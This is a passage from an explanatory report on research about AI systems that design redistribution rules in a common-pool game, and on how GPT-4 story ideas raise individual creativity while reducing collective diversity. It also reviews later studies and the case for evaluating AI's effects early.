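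The researchers also trained the AI system for a different goal, which was to maximise the total amount that players took home over the whole game instead of their votes. They gave it a memory so that it could respond to what had happened earlier.

In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each type of manager for 40 rounds. Equal offers encouraged free riding, and only 5% of those games lasted to the end. When the manager made offers in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so had nothing to return and was excluded for the rest of the game. The Grim strategy in "Social dilemmas among unequals" also makes the punishment for a single lapse permanent.

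Under the AI system, 65% of games lasted, and in 55% of those all four players were still active at the end. Its main advantage over proportional offers was therefore keeping more people in the game. Players' total gains were about 150% higher than under proportional offers, and the Gini coefficient of those gains was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The researchers had not trained the system to reduce inequality.

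The system made unequal offers when the pool was low, favouring players who were likely to replenish it, and more equal offers when the pool was full. When a player returned too little, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Win-Stay Lose-Shift, the strategy that sustained cooperation in Hauser's simulations with Hilbe, also relied on short punishments.

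### A simple rule copied from the AI

The researchers then wrote a much simpler rule that imitates this behaviour. The manager always offers the whole pool. It divides a fraction *w* of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where *R* is the size of the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

Because the exponent is high, the manager begins to share equally only when the pool is nearly full. With 200 units, it divides everything equally. With 190, it divides about a third equally, with 180 about a tenth, and with 150 almost nothing. A player who has dropped out thus returns when the pool holds enough for a worthwhile offer.

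In the second experiment, the simple rule did as well as the AI system on total gains and shared them more equally. The team then trained a new version of the AI system on data from many more games. In a third experiment, with 80 groups under each manager, the new version produced higher gains than the simple rule but again shared them less equally. In questionnaires, players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

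This preference is less clear-cut than it looks. Players in these two experiments may have liked the simple rule better partly because the researchers explained how it worked. The researchers told players under the AI system only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each player also rated only the manager they had just played with, whereas voters in the 2022 study had experienced both options.

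Still, the result matters for value alignment. The AI system achieved a reasonable goal, higher earnings for the group, yet people preferred a rule that earned them slightly less. A designer who measured only total gains would have picked the less popular option. The simple rule also offers a cautious way to use such systems. The AI searches for a good policy, and people turn what it finds into a rule they can read, explain and change.

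A fourth experiment dealt with the worry that players had too little time to learn. Groups played three games in a row, and their gains rose from the first game to the third under the AI system but fell under proportional offers. The authors note other limits: all participants lived in the UK or the US, the team collected no data on age or gender, and success in a stylised game does not guarantee success in a real economy.

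### Where the research stands

Most of the DeepMind team, without Hauser, reviewed the field in June 2025. Tacchetti and colleagues describe it as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" and report that researchers do not consider AI-designed rules ready for real use, especially in areas such as redistribution or public health.

Part of the problem is simulating people accurately. The review discusses the AI Economist, a system that other researchers trained to set taxes in a simulated economy whose inhabitants were AI agents rather than imitations of people. It set marginal tax rates above 50% for every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Imitating real people helps, but it raises a circular problem. The designers need accurate virtual players to find a good rule, but people may behave differently under that rule, and the virtual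 players were not trained on that behaviour.

A later method called HCMD-zero works around this by starting with a random rule. Researchers record how people play and vote under it, train virtual players on the results, use those players to find a better rule, and repeat with new people. After about seven cycles, the method produced a rule that was more popular than strong ones designed by people. Researchers also don't have to choose the rivals that the system trains against.

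Strategic behaviour is a harder problem. People who know that their choices will train a future rule may try to tilt it in their favour, and the review warns that current methods do not guarantee protection against this. It also repeats the concern about majority tyranny and adds that democracy depends on deliberation and institutions as well as voting.

Koster has continued to work on simulated people, and in August 2025 he gave a talk on modelling humans with neural networks, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025). Hauser's interests have moved towards the effects of AI on work and government. His 2026 staff page at the Bennett School of Public Policy includes the Democratic AI paper among his key publications, but not the common-pool study. The first research interest on the page is the impact of AI on productivity and innovation.

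## Generative AI: the short-story experiment and the case for early evaluation

The DeepMind studies used AI to set the rules for a group. Hauser has also studied what happens to a group when its members each use AI for their own work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), published in *Science Advances*, tested whether story ideas from the large language model GPT-4 made people's writing more creative, and whether they made different people's stories more alike. Hauser's co-author, Anil Doshi, works at the UCL School of Management.

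### The experiment

The researchers recruited 293 people in the UK as writers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet, for readers aged roughly 15 to 24. The researchers randomly divided the writers into three groups: 95 wrote unaided, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and 98 could ask for up to five.

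Every idea came from the same short request for a three-sentence summary of a story on the topic. Writers could not reword the request or paste the reply into their story. Asking for an idea was optional, but 88% of the writers who could ask did so, and those in the five-idea group asked for 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser compared all the writers who were offered ideas, including those who declined, with those who were not. Leaving out the writers who declined might have made the results reflect the kind of person who asks for help.

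A separate group of 600 readers then each rated six stories on nine-point scales, before learning that some writers had used AI. "Novelty" combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. "Usefulness" meant how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

| Change compared with unaided writers | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
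| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | +5.5% | +11.5% |

The gains were modest. When writers could use up to five AI ideas, their stories' novelty rose by 0.31 points on a nine-point scale and usefulness by 0.45. Readers also found these stories better written and more enjoyable, but not funnier, although the University of Exeter's press release, *AI found to boost individual creativity*, lists "funnier" among the improvements.

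Before the experiment, the researchers measured each writer's creativity by asking for ten words as different from one another as possible and using software to score how far apart the meanings were. Low scorers gained the most from five GPT-4 ideas and caught up with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing. GPT-4 therefore improved the weaker stories, but the researchers found no sign that it made the best ones better than what creative people write alone.

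### Measuring similarity

To compare the stories' content, the researchers used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of the overall size of the numbers in each list. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, score 24/25, or 0.96. Identical lists score 1. Doshi and Hauser multiplied the scores by 100 and compared each story with the average of all the other stories in its group.

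Stories written without AI had similarity scores of about 90. The average was 0.87 points higher among writers offered one AI idea and 0.72 points higher among those offered five. The paper reports these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.10-point range of scores among the unaided stories. The Exeter press release mistakenly called the first figure "a 10.7% increase in similarity", when the score rose by about 1%.

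That understates the effect, because all short adventure stories score highly on this measure. It is fairer to compare the change with how much individual stories usually differ from the average. By that standard, the one-idea group moved by roughly half a standard deviation, a medium-sized shift.

This is probably because writers stayed close to the ideas GPT-4 gave them. Stories from the two AI groups were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were.

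### Is this a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser write that their result "resembles a social dilemma". Writers who learn that AI ideas earn better ratings have a reason to use them, but stories become less varied as more writers do so. In the press release, Hauser called this a "downward spiral".

The comparison can be made exact. Suppose each of *n* writers gains *g* by using AI, and each one's use costs the group *L* in lost variety, shared equally. Using AI pays for an individual if *g* is greater than *L*/*n*. Everyone ends up worse off if all of them use it and *L* is greater than *g*. The dilemma therefore exists when:

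*L*/*n* < *g* < *L*

The experiment estimates *g* in rating points. It also shows that variety falls, but it doesn't measure the value of that loss, so *L* is unknown. If readers care much more about good stories than about varied ones, they could be better off when every writer uses AI.

Much of the loss would also fall on readers, who do not decide whether writers use AI, so all the writers could gain while their readers lost out. This is more like Hauser's game about future generations, where players who took too much left strangers to bear the loss, than a public goods game, where the same people gain and lose.

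Another difference from the public goods game is that the incentive to use AI might weaken as more writers used it, whereas free riding pays equally well whatever the others do. Readers in this experiment saw a mixture of aided and unaided stories. If every writer drew on the same model, its plots might stop seeming novel and an unaided story might stand out. The incentive was also less obvious to writers than to readers, since writers with access to AI ideas did not rate their own stories any higher than unaided writers rated theirs.

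### What later studies found

The experiment used very short texts, one fixed request and a model from 2023. Writers could not converse with the model, and nobody paid them to be original. Doshi and Hauser acknowledged these limits and suggested studies that would relax them. Other researchers have since run several of these studies.

The two main findings have held up on average. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creative tasks, but the variety of their ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations. The figure for variety comes from only six comparisons in four studies, and two of the six are Doshi and Hauser's own, so it is not an independent check. For creative writing alone, the average gain in creativity was close to zero, with a wide margin of error.

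In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people chat with a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, as they liked. In one trial, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, and in another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

Most participants with AI asked it for a complete draft. The drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with a variation on "I woke up". People then edited them heavily, which restored much of the variety, but on 19 of 28 tests the finished texts were still more alike than those of people writing alone. The originality bonus clearly increased variety among AI users in the camera trial. In the smaller story trial, the difference was mostly in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Even with the bonus,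 AI users' texts were less varied than those of people writing alone.

This matters for the social dilemma because the bonus changes what each writer gains. If publishers reward work that stands out, writers who add to the sameness bear some of the harm themselves. Participants in the story trial who kept little of the AI's wording wrote texts about as varied as unaided ones, but people with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its wording.

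**Ideas or polish.** Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors, for example about the most boring class they had ever taken. One group received AI-generated metaphors to start from. Another wrote their own and received help only with a short explanation of it. The researchers used Doshi and Hauser's similarity measure, on a scale from 0 to 1:

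| Average similarity of the metaphors | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI helps with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The loss of variety came almost entirely from AI-supplied ideas, the kind of help writers received in the 2024 experiment. However, when the researchers measured metaphors and explanations together, AI-supplied ideas and AI polishing both made the texts more alike. Polishing seems to keep the ideas varied while giving them a common style.

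Dong and Yakura also found a conflict between private and collective interests. Independent raters judged the metaphors more apt and better explained when AI supplied the ideas, so an individual writer had a reason to accept them. The polishing option preserved more of the group's variety but did not clearly improve the ratings of non-native speakers' metaphors.

### Can different prompts restore variety?

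In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, all writers on a given topic received ideas from the same model, given the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that this had caused the convergence. They used OpenAI's o1-preview to write ten author personas with different backgrounds and tastes. They then had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, produce 30 plots in the style of each. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83 out of 100, compared with 91 for plots from the original prompt.

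They then repeated the story experiment with these plots. Stories by writers offered one plot were 0.49 points less similar than unaided stories, and stories by writers offered up to five were 0.36 points less similar. Neither difference was statistically significant on the original measure. With only 97 stories, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, a rough 95% margin of error around the one-plot result runs from −1.4 to +0.5, which excludes the increase of 0.87 that Doshi and Hauser found. This comparison is weakened because it spans two experiments, as no group in the new one received ideas from the original request.

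Personas do not always make AI-generated ideas more varied. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier study of business ideas and found that GPT-4's ideas were more alike when it took on random personas than when it was given an ordinary request. This held in all four comparisons. In their own work on product ideas for students, however, personas, design constraints and step-by-step instructions all increased variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personas based on ordinary people produced more varied ideas than "creative" ones with GPT-4o, but the advantage was smaller with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so the type of persona may matter less than it did.

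Terwiesch and colleagues also compared models working without human writers. Their variety score is one minus the average similarity between ideas:

| Source of the product ideas | Release date | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.773 |
| Four models pooled | – | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
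| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

Most later models in the comparison produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but progress was uneven, and o3-mini repeatedly generated ideas for desk organisers. A pool of ideas from four companies' models came close to the human score, with no statistically significant difference between them.

Dong and Yakura got a less encouraging result for metaphors. They gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, descriptions of the study's participants and asked the models to write in the participants' place. The best simulated group's writing was only about three-quarters as varied as the unaided human group's. Raising the randomness setting increased variety, but GPT-4o mini approached human variety only when about one word in seven was gibberish.

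### What happens as more people use AI

Hauser's warning was about widespread use, which the 2024 experiment did not test directly. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how variety depends on the share of people, *x*, who use an AI system:

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*ₕ + *x*² *D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*ₕₐ

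Here *D*ₕ is the average difference between two unaided texts, *D*ₐ between two aided texts, and *D*ₕₐ between an unaided text and an aided one. The formula weights each average by how often a random pair of texts will be of that kind.

Suppose *D*ₕ is 0.50, *D*ₐ is 0.30 and *D*ₕₐ is 0.55. Variety is 0.50 when nobody uses AI and rises slightly, to 0.508, when a fifth of people do. It falls to 0.475 when half do and to 0.30 when everyone does. The first users can add variety because their texts differ from everyone else's, but the same behaviour reduces variety once it is common. A small trial of an AI tool could miss this loss.

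Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on very short stories and scientific hypotheses. When all users relied on the same model, variety generally fell as AI use spread. Copying the AI's answer improved quality and saved time the most, but it also reduced variety the most, which fits Hauser's account of the incentives. When the AI supplied ideas but people wrote the final text, variety ended slightly below the unaided level for stories and above it for hypotheses. Mixing five models and many personas reduced the loss of variety in most settings. The researchers simulated the spread of AI by combining texts from separate groups, so they did not observe how people behave when everyone around them uses it.

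These studies narrow the original claim. AI help reduces variety when many people take ideas from the same source, but much less when they start from their own ideas or use different models. People outside an experiment may not do either, since the quickest way to use AI is often to accept its first answer.

### The case for early evaluation

In 2025, Hauser and three co-authors, J. Blumenau, M. Light and L. Shelmerdine, published a comment in *Nature* under the title "Why evaluating the impact of AI needs to start now". Light is presumably Miriam Light, who jointly heads the social research profession in the Prime Minister's office, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. She and Hauser have worked together on training for government researchers.

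One practical reason to start early is that a randomised trial needs a comparison group without AI, and such groups are becoming harder to maintain. In their writing experiment, Doshi and Hauser excluded three writers in the unaided group who admitted to using AI. For their 2026 writing experiment, Dong and Yakura installed software to detect people switching to another window, and it ended 24 sessions in the unaided group. Once a government department has given an AI tool to all its staff, it may have no comparison group left.

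Early results also go out of date. A manager who tested the original GPT-4 for product ideas in 2023 would have found far less variety than GPT-4 Turbo offered a year later. Researchers therefore have reason to repeat evaluations and to design them so they can tell which findings depend on a particular model.

The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) deals with some of these difficulties. It recommends considering alternatives to randomised trials, such as quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups that were not formed at random. It also asks evaluators to describe exactly what they are comparing an AI system with. "Business as usual" is a poor description if staff already use chatbots informally.

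The guidance came from the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. Hauser is a senior advisor to the task force, but that does not mean he wrote the guidance. PublicTechnology, a news site covering government technology, reports that the task force created it with the Department for Transport and the consultancy Frontier Economics. According to the site, the 54-page document is an annex to the Magenta Book, the government's handbook on evaluation, and it warns that many AI projects will need "more substantial" evaluation than other policies because of their risks and uncertainty.

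Hauser's role in training civil servants is better documented. In December 2025 the University of Exeter announced that he had helped create a 12-month AI programme for social researchers in the Prime Minister's office, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. He taught many of the sessions and brought in outside experts on statistics, interviews, literature reviews and ethics. He presented the programme as a way to build "a more innovative and capable civil service research community".

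He also sits on the government's Evaluation and Trial Advice Panel and on an advisory board for digital and AI skills, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy. The school says he has advised the UK, US and Australian governments, the UN and the OECD on evaluating policies and using AI responsibly in the public sector. The AI topics on his Cambridge profile are productivity, innovation, creativity, the design of rules for groups, unethical behaviour and evaluation. Catastrophic risk from AI does not appear among the profile's research interests or in the titles of its 13 key publications.
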